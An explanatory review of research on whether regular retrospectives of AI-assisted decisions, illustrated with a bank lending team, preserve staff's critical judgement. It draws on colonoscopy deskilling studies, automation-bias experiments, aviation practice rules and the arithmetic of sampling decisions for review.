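# Do regular reviews of AI-assisted decisions keep people thinking critically? What the research finds

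## The question and the terms it needs

Staff in many organisations now use advice from an AI system to decide, for example, which loans to grant, which scans to send to a specialist or which applicants to interview. They still make the decision and are responsible for noticing when the advice is wrong. That responsibility is easy to neglect when the advice is nearly always right, so some organisations hold regular reviews in which staff go back over decisions they made with AI advice. The organisations hope these reviews will keep staff thinking critically.

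In a bank's lending team, for example, an AI system reads each application and recommends approving or declining it. A loan officer then looks at the file and the recommendation and decides. Once a month, the officers meet to look at a sample of past decisions and discuss where they followed the system, where they overruled it and how the loans turned out. This is a retrospective, or review for short, meaning a repeated meeting or exercise in which people examine past decisions they made with AI advice. The reviews might make the officers more alert to bad recommendations. They might also have no effect, or persuade the officers that the system rarely makes mistakes and leave them less inclined to check its recommendations.

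### What counts as a review

The most similar practice with a long research record is the after-action review, or debrief, in which a team discusses a specific event in a structured way, covering what they meant to happen, what happened, why, and what to change. *Debriefs* (Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues, 2018) defines the practice broadly, as a meeting in which colleagues discuss something they recently did together, make sense of it and try to learn from it. A fire crew debriefs a particular call, whereas the lending team reviews a month of small decisions, most of which went fine, so a bank can learn only so much from evidence about fire crews.

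People easily confuse a retrospective with a check made before the decision. A second officer who reads the file before the bank commits any money can stop a bad loan, while the monthly meeting can only affect later ones. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call the earlier check real-time oversight, meaning that someone halts, changes or overrides a single AI output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-written report on a patient.

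A technical audit examines the model instead, to check whether its error rate has drifted and whether it needs retraining. This is part of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, which addresses patterns across many cases to prevent future harm. Systemic oversight also includes changes to the people and the organisation around the system, so a retrospective fits there too. Still, a bank's model and its officers' judgement can improve or worsen independently of each other.

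Retrospectives are harder to keep separate from staff appraisals in practice. An appraisal rates a person, whereas a retrospective is meant to help people learn from the decisions. But Allen and colleagues list performance management, along with experiential learning and corrective action, among the purposes of debriefs in organisations. An officer who suspects that the monthly meeting will affect a pay decision has a reason to defend past choices instead of examining them.

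### What researchers mean by critical thinking

Some researchers treat critical thinking as a disposition. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) adapt a definition from Robert Ennis, a philosopher of education, and apply "reflective thinking about what to believe or do" to AI systems and their output. They divide it into verifying what the AI produces, reflecting on the consequences of relying on it, and being motivated to learn how such systems work and fail. Across six studies with 1,341 people, they developed a 13-item questionnaire to measure this disposition. In the last study, people with higher scores judged more accurately whether a chatbot's statements were true. However, the questionnaire measures a general tendency, not how an officer handled a particular file.

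In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) start instead from Bloom's taxonomy, an education scheme that lists six kinds of mental activity: recall, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. They collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people. For each example, they asked whether the person had thought critically and whether AI had made each of the six activities take more or less effort. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. Asking them made sense because a person who sends off an AI draft unaltered may have read it closely and found nothing to change, which the finished document would not show.

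Self-report still has well-known weaknesses. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that it captures what people believe about their skill rather than the skill itself. Some self-report measures are also very coarse. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) based its main outcome on one yes/no question about whether the respondent had engaged in reflective or critical thinking on the task. Someone who glanced at one reference and someone who redid the whole analysis would both answer yes, and only a follow-up question about tactics could distinguish them. People misjudge even simpler facts about their own behaviour. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%.

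In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan for a writing task. Before judging the result, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would follow if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. The question about assumptions did most to stop people accepting bad output, but users thought the what-if question was more helpful. Feedback forms may therefore be a poor way to evaluate reviews.

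### Measures based on behaviour

A more direct method is to give people AI work with mistakes in it and see what they catch. Peh and colleagues describe their own test, the SIAA Standard, which scores such tasks on both the errors a person catches and the true statements the person wrongly changes. Both scores are necessary because someone who flags every line will catch every error. Peh and colleagues say the argument for the test's validity still needs support.

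Where the AI recommends one of two options, researchers can count agreement. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, give the definitions that most of this work needs:

- Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, as a share of the cases in which it is wrong.
- Under-reliance means rejecting the AI when it is right, as a share of the cases in which it is right.

The two shares have different denominators, which matters a great deal once the AI is much more often right than wrong.

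Over-reliance is a measurable rate. Automation bias, which may contribute to it, is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or miss what the system fails to flag, despite evidence to the contrary. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, call the two resulting errors commission and omission. A loan officer makes an error of commission by approving an application because the system recommended it, although the payslips in the file contradict the recommendation, and an error of omission by missing a forged document because no warning appeared. Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system because it usually works. Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are distinct, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful here because an officer may stop opening the files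 in March but make no wrong decision until the system errs in June, and a count of over-reliance would not detect the change until then.

Lee and colleagues note that a person may also accept an AI answer that is correct but mediocre, which is a lapse in critical thinking but not strictly over-reliance.

People can also agree with the AI by coincidence. If an officer would have approved the bad loan anyway, the usual measure still counts the approval as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 addressed this by having people decide both before and after seeing the advice. A bank that keeps only the final decision cannot compare the two. The experiments also differ from the work of a lending team, because 20 of the 22 used lay people, most measured one-off interactions, and few looked at how reliance changes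 over time. The measures also assume a fixed right answer, which a memo or plan written by generative AI often lacks.

All of these counts depend on ground-truth feedback, meaning information from outside the AI on whether its advice was correct. For loans, this feedback is late and incomplete. A borrower may take two years to default, and an applicant the bank turned away never gets the chance to repay.

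The remaining measure is unaided performance, which is how well people do the task without AI. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used it in randomised trials with 1,222 people, who did better while they had AI help and then worse without it. A low unaided score may point to skill erosion, the loss of the ability to do or check a task because automation has removed the practice. It may also have other causes. Liu's participants gave up more readily too, which lowers a score even if they still have the ability.

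### Why the measures disagree

Unaided performance is only loosely related to good judgement with AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two older language models (GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B). They estimated each person's unaided ability and ability with AI. The highest correlation they found between the two was 0.64, and by their most cautious estimate, at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI could not be predicted from unaided ability. A review could therefore improve how officers handle recommendations without changing their unaided lending skill, or the reverse.

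They also reanalysed an experiment closer to the lending team's situation. In it, 1,621 people received fixed advice with an explanation but had no conversation with the AI. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. Participants varied nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their judgement. An officer's accuracy would then change whenever the AI's error rate changed, even if the officer's thinking did not.

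The most important disagreement is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the lending team makes 200 decisions, each between two options, and someone later establishes the right answer to every one. The AI was right in 180 cases and wrong in 20. The team then starts its monthly reviews, and the officers become warier over the next 200 decisions. The AI is as accurate as before.

| | Before the reviews | After the reviews |
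|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 30% |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 180) | 18 | 36 |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 20% |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 170 (85%) | 158 (79%) |
| Correct decisions by the AI alone | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |

Before the reviews, the officers made 170 correct decisions, accepting 162 good recommendations and overruling 8 bad ones. Afterwards they made 158, accepting 144 good recommendations and overruling 14 bad ones. Over-reliance halved, so the reviews would look like a success in a study that reported only that figure. But the bank made 12 more mistakes overall, because the officers had become more sceptical of good recommendations as well as bad ones.

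If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *o* is over-reliance and *u* is under-reliance, the team's accuracy is *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*). With *p* at 0.9, a percentage point of under-reliance affects nine times as many decisions as a point of over-reliance. The officers' 30-point fall in over-reliance would have raised accuracy only if under-reliance had risen by less than about 3 points, but it rose by 10. The same changes would have raised accuracy if the AI had been right less than 75% of the time. The AI's accuracy therefore matters when interpreting laboratory results. One of the two models in the experiments by Li and colleagues, which predicted whether defendants would reoffend, was right 62% of the time. With a model that accurate, the changes in reliance would have raised the lending team's accuracy by about 5 points.

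The officers in the example became better at telling good advice from bad, but also so much more willing to object that the extra false alarms outweighed the gain. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these two changes. Sensitivity (*d′*) is how well people tell two kinds of case apart, and the criterion (*c*) is how much evidence they want before they act. Here, *H* is the share of wrong recommendations that the officers reject, *F* is the share of right ones they reject, and *Z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), rises from 1.03 to 1.37. The criterion, −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)], drops from 0.77 to 0.16.

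Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind in real people. They asked 290 participants to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some with recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence before accepting a theme, so they made a different mix of errors, which measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed. Participants who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling whether a theme was present, but they were no less prone to the shift.

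Whether the lending team's 158 is worse than its 170 depends on what each kind of mistake costs. With the reviews, the team rejected 6 more wrong recommendations but also 18 more right ones. If following a wrong recommendation costs the bank more than three times as much as rejecting a right one, the team's mistakes cost less in total when it is warier. A bank can work this out only if it records both kinds of error.

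### The evidence available

No published study appears to have randomly assigned teams to periodic reviews of their AI-assisted decisions and then measured their independent judgement. The available research is indirect. It includes measurements of judgement at work, theories of how people learn from looking back, trials of debriefs in other settings, experiments on feedback and accountability, case studies of firms, and surveys. Many of the trials report an effect size (*d*), which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If teams that hold debriefs average 75 points on a test and teams without them average 70, with a standard deviation of 10, then *d* is 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

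## How judgement changes when AI is in routine use

Regular reviews are worth holding only if people's judgement tends to suffer when they work with AI every day. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyse the video as the doctor works and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors already judge the quality of colonoscopy by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Researchers can also use the rate to see how well doctors perform with the AI switched off, which most offices have no routine way to measure for their own staff.

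### A fall in detection without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often doctors found adenomas before and after four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. In the three months or so before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy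 hardly changed.

All four centres introduced the AI within a few weeks of each other, and the study had no comparison group that went without it. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed up appointments. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which would have been the obvious way to check.

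The later group of patients was also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and included more men, which should raise it. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not fully adjust for the reason for the colonoscopy, which was unknown for 37% of patients. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. If those rates were unusually high that autumn by chance, they would have fallen anyway.

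The results from the days with AI are also hard to explain. With the system on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is better than the 22.4% they managed without it in the same months but no better than the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. Perhaps the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas and the AI made up only part of the loss. Or the new patients and heavier workload may have made adenomas harder to find with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They point out that if using AI on some days makes doctors less effective on the others, the comparison group in a randomised trial of these systems does worse than usual, and the AI looks better than it is.

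### Lost skill or less effort

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors had not necessarily lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when the AI was off, which concerns effort rather than ability. They also argue that the skill of such experienced doctors was unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, the doctors were unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months. Automation complacency that carried over into the days without AI seems a more likely explanation than skill erosion. The difference matters for reviews because a meeting might persuade people to look harder, but it cannot replace practice they have missed.

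In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more benign interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably handles one part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others. A doctor who scans less for polyps might take more care to expose hidden parts of the bowel or to decide which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately and scheduling periods of work with the AI off. Three of the study's researchers replied to this letter and two others, calling their work hypothesis-generating and asking for rigorous trials.

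### Later colonoscopy studies

The next two studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Every doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp.

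| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate of 36.3% afterwards is weak evidence that they also learned from it, because the improvement almost disappears once the analysis accounts for who did the examinations. Three doctors with below-average rates did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds at the start (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent figure in Poland was 0.69, so a fall that large seems unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different things.

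Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any harm might fade once AI use ends. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill. If so, an organisation that keeps its AI could still see the harm when staff occasionally have to work without it. The Norwegian study also lacked a comparison group. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss.

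The Japanese evidence makes the timing explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. As in Poland, AI remained in use throughout. They compared 4,712 colonoscopies, matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre introduced AI continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI system on its team. Doctors may also have improved over the three years for reasons other than AI.

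*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny, mostly harmless growths. Doctors working without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas and found invasive cancer more than twice as often as doctors working with it. The study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. Still, a detection rate that counts all adenomas equally would not show this kind of distraction.

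Doctors can do better when AI is available, whatever happens to their performance without it. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on a study in which the US veterans' health service randomly chose 42 facilities to receive an AI system and compared them with 97 others. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the rest. Jason Dominitz, the study's first author, said it remains an open question whether experienced doctors will become worse at finding polyps on their own. Any loss of vigilance would therefore do harm when the AI is unavailable or makes a mistake, and that harm could easily be missed in average results with AI.

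### Attention and the quality of the AI

Colonoscopy records don't measure how hard doctors looked for what they found or missed. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School, studies attention more directly. It starts from a simple model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves. A very good AI may then replace human judgement instead of adding to it, and the person and the AI together may do worse than a person working with a weaker AI.

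Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. The task had right answers, since the recruiters were judging applicants' mathematical ability and the data came from an international test of adult skills (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). According to *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, he randomly assigned recruiters an AI that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, or no AI, and told them which they had. Recruiters with the 75% system outperformed those with the 85% system. They spent longer on each application, checked the AI's recommendations and learned where it tended to go wrong. Recruiters with better AI worked faster and delegated more.

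He assigned the systems at random, so differences between the recruiters cannot easily explain the result, whereas differences between patients might explain the one in Poland. But the recruiters with the weaker AI both knew it was weak and saw more of its mistakes, and either of these could have kept them alert. If the accuracy figure alone makes people relax, a review that reports a very low error rate could do the same. The recruiters also judged only one set of résumés and would never have to work with the people they chose. The experiment shows how people respond to an AI they believe is good, but not how their judgement changes over months of using one.

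### Pilots and reactor operators

Aviation has faced this problem for longer because autopilots took over much of the flying decades ago. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) review the main studies as background to a model of how organisations maintain the skill of checking. In a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, airline pilots who relied on automation had kept their manual control better than the cognitive skills that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. This is worrying for loan officers, whose work is almost entirely cognitive.

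Recent practice seems to matter more than a long career. In a 2016 study, Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying predicted the pilots' performance better than total flying experience did. A 2010 study by Ebbatson and colleagues also found a link between recent flying and manual handling. Both studies are observational, so other differences between pilots who had flown a lot recently and those who had not could explain the results.

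In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited a rise in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training. In 2016, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA had no way to ensure pilots kept up their manual flying and had little ability to find out how often they flew manually.

Some rules go further and set a minimum amount of practice:

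- An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.
- A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. One who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty.
- Reactor operators must also pass an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

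In a retrospective, by contrast, loan officers discuss last month's loans without assessing a new application unaided, and nobody has tested whether they still could. However, the rules do not establish how much practice is enough. Gan and Gan point out that none of this evidence isolates how a change in practice affects people's later ability to catch errors unaided, or shows how long retraining takes to restore that ability.

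### People who trust the AI too little

Some experiments find that people rely on AI too little, the opposite of the worry discussed so far. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid people online to judge whether factual statements were true or false. For some statements, participants also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that statements the AI rated 90% likely to be true were true about 90% of the time. Someone who simply follows an estimate of *x* will therefore be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger.

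When the AI was confident, participants did significantly worse than that. They gave its estimates too little weight, almost entirely because they were too sure of their own judgement, not because they distrusted the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts, but this had only a small effect on the quality of their own information.

The best arrangement in the experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the rest to people. Showing people the AI's estimates for those cases added almost nothing. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

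These participants were untrained, and a loan officer may know things about a borrower that the bank's AI does not. But the result suggests that if a monthly review simply urges officers to be more sceptical, those who already overrate their own judgement could overrule more good recommendations. This is how the lending team in the earlier example lost accuracy.

Professional training might help people avoid one kind of mistake without making the other worse. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

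In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These percentages are shares of all these trials, not the over-reliance and under-reliance rates defined earlier. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed the AI in 8.3% of the trials in which it was wrong, and the public in 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had reportedly been tested extensively as when it was still in training, while the public made almost no distinction.

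Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain why the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. They were also much better at the task before they received any advice, with 77% correct in the practice rounds against 52% for the public, and people who can see the right answer have less reason to follow wrong advice. The difference in trust remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Timing could also matter, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. Even if training did improve the cadets' calibration, it did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

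### Long periods, office work and generative AI

Little of this research resembles the work of a lending team. The Polish study covered about three months of AI use, and the recruiters and fact-checkers did short, one-off tasks. The longest colonoscopy studies lasted three years or more, but their doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of how clinicians perform without AI after using it.

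There is even less evidence of this kind for office work. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a study of accountants who forgot how to do routine tasks after using automated software, though not AI, for more than a decade. Most offices have no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate, so a decline in skill could go unnoticed for years.

Much of the evidence on generative AI concerns learning rather than the loss of skills people already have. In a randomised trial, researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task, then quizzed them on what they had learned. Engineers with an AI assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for those without, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors. The quiz focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because engineers need those skills to oversee code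 that AI writes. The trial tested people after one short task, so it cannot show whether the engineers using AI would have caught up with more practice.

New staff may face a different risk from experienced ones, because they could start using AI before they have learned to do the job themselves. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* raised this concern about trainee doctors but acknowledged that there is no direct evidence from medical training.

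Generative AI can also take over more of the task than colonoscopy systems do. A doctor still has to steer the camera and watch the screen while the AI marks possible polyps. An officer who asks a chatbot to write a credit memo may never do the first analysis, and could therefore lose skill faster than the colonoscopy results suggest. Testing this would require following office staff for months or years as they use generative AI and regularly measuring how well they work without it.

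## How reviews could help or harm judgement

A monthly review can change what the lending team's officers know or expect when they open the next file. This could plausibly improve their judgement in several ways and harm it in several others. No trials have tested these effects directly, so the arguments for them rely on arithmetic, economic models and records of quality checks in radiology.

### Reasons to expect a benefit

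The simplest way a review could help is by revealing the AI's errors. Suppose an officer approved a loan on the system's advice, and reviewers find that the applicant's payslips were forged. The officer now knows to check payslips more carefully. This works only if the review includes a case the AI got wrong, someone can tell that it was wrong, and the lesson still applies. If the bank has since retrained its model, the officers may be learning about mistakes the system no longer makes.

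A review could also make people explain their reasons. An officer who has to justify an approval may realise that the only reason was the AI's recommendation. But a month later, the officer may have forgotten the real reason and come up with a better one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that people record their own view before they see the AI's. This should make them less likely to anchor on the recommendation, and it leaves a record for reviewers to examine. The paper makes many other proposals and does not test any of them.

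People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for a decision, but reviews create less pressure to check than they seem to. Suppose the team makes 200 decisions a month and reviews 20 of them, and the AI is wrong 5% of the time. If an officer accepts a recommendation without opening the file, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the recommendation is wrong and a 1 in 10 chance that the file is reviewed. The officer would therefore have to answer for a wrong decision after only about 1 in 200 skipped checks.

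Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into checking an AI's output, and the employer pays according to whether the final answers are correct. Effort makes a difference only when the AI errs, which happens with probability *p*. When pay rises in proportion to correct answers, the minimum payment that sustains a given level of effort is proportional to 1/*p*, so cutting the AI's error rate from 5% to 1% makes that minimum five times as large. More complicated payment rules and random spot checks don't remove the problem. Their solution is for the employer to make the AI give a wrong answer on a small random share of tasks and pay a bonus to people who correct it, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI fails by itself.

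The proof assumes that workers care only about money and effort, and it covers only reviews of whether an answer was right. A reviewer who can see whether the officer opened the payslips will notice a skipped check even when the AI was right. That raises the chance of catching one from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10.

Reviews might also show officers more clearly where the AI fails, so that they check the files that most need it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a model in which workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI affect how they divide their effort, which helps determine whether a better AI produces better joint results. To correct such beliefs, officers need to know how the AI did both when they followed it and when they overruled it.

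People who overrule an AI system may never find out whether they were right. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan study this problem in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, using the example of a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends biopsies. If the doctor overrules the machine and does no biopsy, there is no result to show which of them was right. The same is true when a loan officer turns down an applicant the system recommended. A review meeting can't supply the missing result in either case.

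### How many cases a review needs

Suppose again that the AI is wrong in 5% of its recommendations, and that officers catch half of these errors. The other half leave an uncaught error in 2.5% of all decisions. The probability that a random sample of 20 decisions contains none of them is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. For a 95% chance of at least one, the team would have to review about 119 cases. The numbers get worse as the AI improves:

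| AI error rate | Decisions with an uncaught error | Chance that 20 cases contain none | Cases for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 60% | 119 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 90% | 598 |

With the 5% error rate, a year of monthly reviews would cover 240 cases and include about six uncaught errors. If six officers share the work equally, they would average one each, and each officer has a 36% chance of going the year without seeing one of their own. A meeting that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that officers are catching errors, but they could easily take it as reassurance.

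These figures also hold only if reviewers recognise every error. If they miss half, as the officers did, the chance of finding nothing in 20 cases rises to 78%. Measuring whether the officers are improving takes far more data. To estimate within about 10 percentage points what share of AI errors they catch, the bank would need roughly 96 AI errors, and finding that many would take more than 1,900 randomly chosen decisions.

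Random reviews in medicine find very little. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) describes a Canadian radiology practice that did not use AI, where software randomly picked earlier reports for colleagues to grade. In 1,705 reviews, they found 10 clinically significant discrepancies, about one per 170 reviews.

### Which decisions to review

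Since random samples contain so few errors, a bank might prefer to discuss the cases in which officers disagreed with the AI. Take 1,000 decisions with the same 5% error rate, and suppose officers reject 10% of good recommendations:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer followed the AI | 855 | 25 |
| Officer overruled the AI | 95 | 25 |

The 120 disagreements include every good recommendation the officers rejected and every bad one they caught. They include none of the 25 bad recommendations the officers followed, because following a recommendation counts as agreeing with it. A review of disagreements alone could reveal under-reliance but would miss over-reliance.

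The bank could get around this by comparing decisions with an independent opinion, such as a view the officer recorded beforehand or a different system's output. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tried something similar at two Dutch hospitals. Software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with reports that radiologists had already signed, and flagged 5,289 apparent differences. A radiologist employed by the software company reviewed these at about three seconds each and picked out 47 possible misses, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of them. Nobody reviewed the 19,815 cases where the software found no difference, so any abnormality that both the radiologist and the software missed would have gone undetected.

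A study's statistics can also leave out errors that people and the AI share. In part of *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, the AI alone and radiologists who could use it disagreed on 144 of 1,143 cases. The AI was wrong in 68 cases and the radiologists in 76. These add up to 144, so the totals include no case in which both were wrong. There may have been none, but the totals would be the same if the study had counted every agreement as correct.

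Another option is to review the loans that went bad. This includes some errors that nobody had caught, but also sensible decisions that were unlucky. It leaves out careless approvals that borrowers happened to repay and good applicants the bank turned away.

### Judging decisions by how they turned out

Suppose the bank approves 900 sound loans, of which 3% default, and 100 unsound ones, of which 15% default. That makes 27 defaults among the sound loans and 15 among the unsound. If the bank reviewed only defaults, nearly two-thirds of the cases would be good decisions, and 85 of the 100 bad decisions would never be reviewed.

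Officers who treat those 27 approvals as mistakes are showing outcome bias, judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person could have known. They may also show hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Once officers know that a borrower defaulted, a short gap in the employment history may look like an obvious warning. They could learn to reject everyone with such a gap, or to blame the AI for a reasonable recommendation.

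A trial of AI for prioritising chest X-rays, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, shows how misleading an outcome can be. Some patients were diagnosed with cancer after the person reading their X-ray had dismissed an AI finding. The researchers knew of only a few cases in which a review found that the reader had definitely made an error, although in retrospect the dismissals look like clear cases of ignoring good advice.

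Later information can still be useful. The Canadian graders had the patient's newer scan when they judged the older report, which may have helped them spot things their colleagues had missed. It may also have made those things seem more obvious than they had been, and the study could not separate the two effects. The lending team could reduce the problem by judging each file on the information available at the time and writing down a verdict before finding out what happened to the loan.

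### Other ways a review could backfire

Officers might check less if they think the monthly review will catch what they miss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises a model by Athey and colleagues that shows a similar effect, in which workers have less reason to gather information when an AI often makes the final decision. Officers would be wrong to rely on the review as a final check, because it covers a tenth of the decisions and happens after the bank has committed the money. The danger should be smaller where officers know this.

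The review could also become a formality. In the Canadian programme, radiologists left 24% of their assigned reviews undone, and one completed only 75 of 288. In the reviews that were completed, they agreed with the original report 99.1% of the time. Most of those reports were probably fine, but O'Keeffe and colleagues suspected that some reviewers had recorded full agreement despite minor disagreements. In their survey, 88% of the radiologists whose reports came up for review called the process worthwhile, but only 26% said it had prompted them to read up on a subject or attend training.

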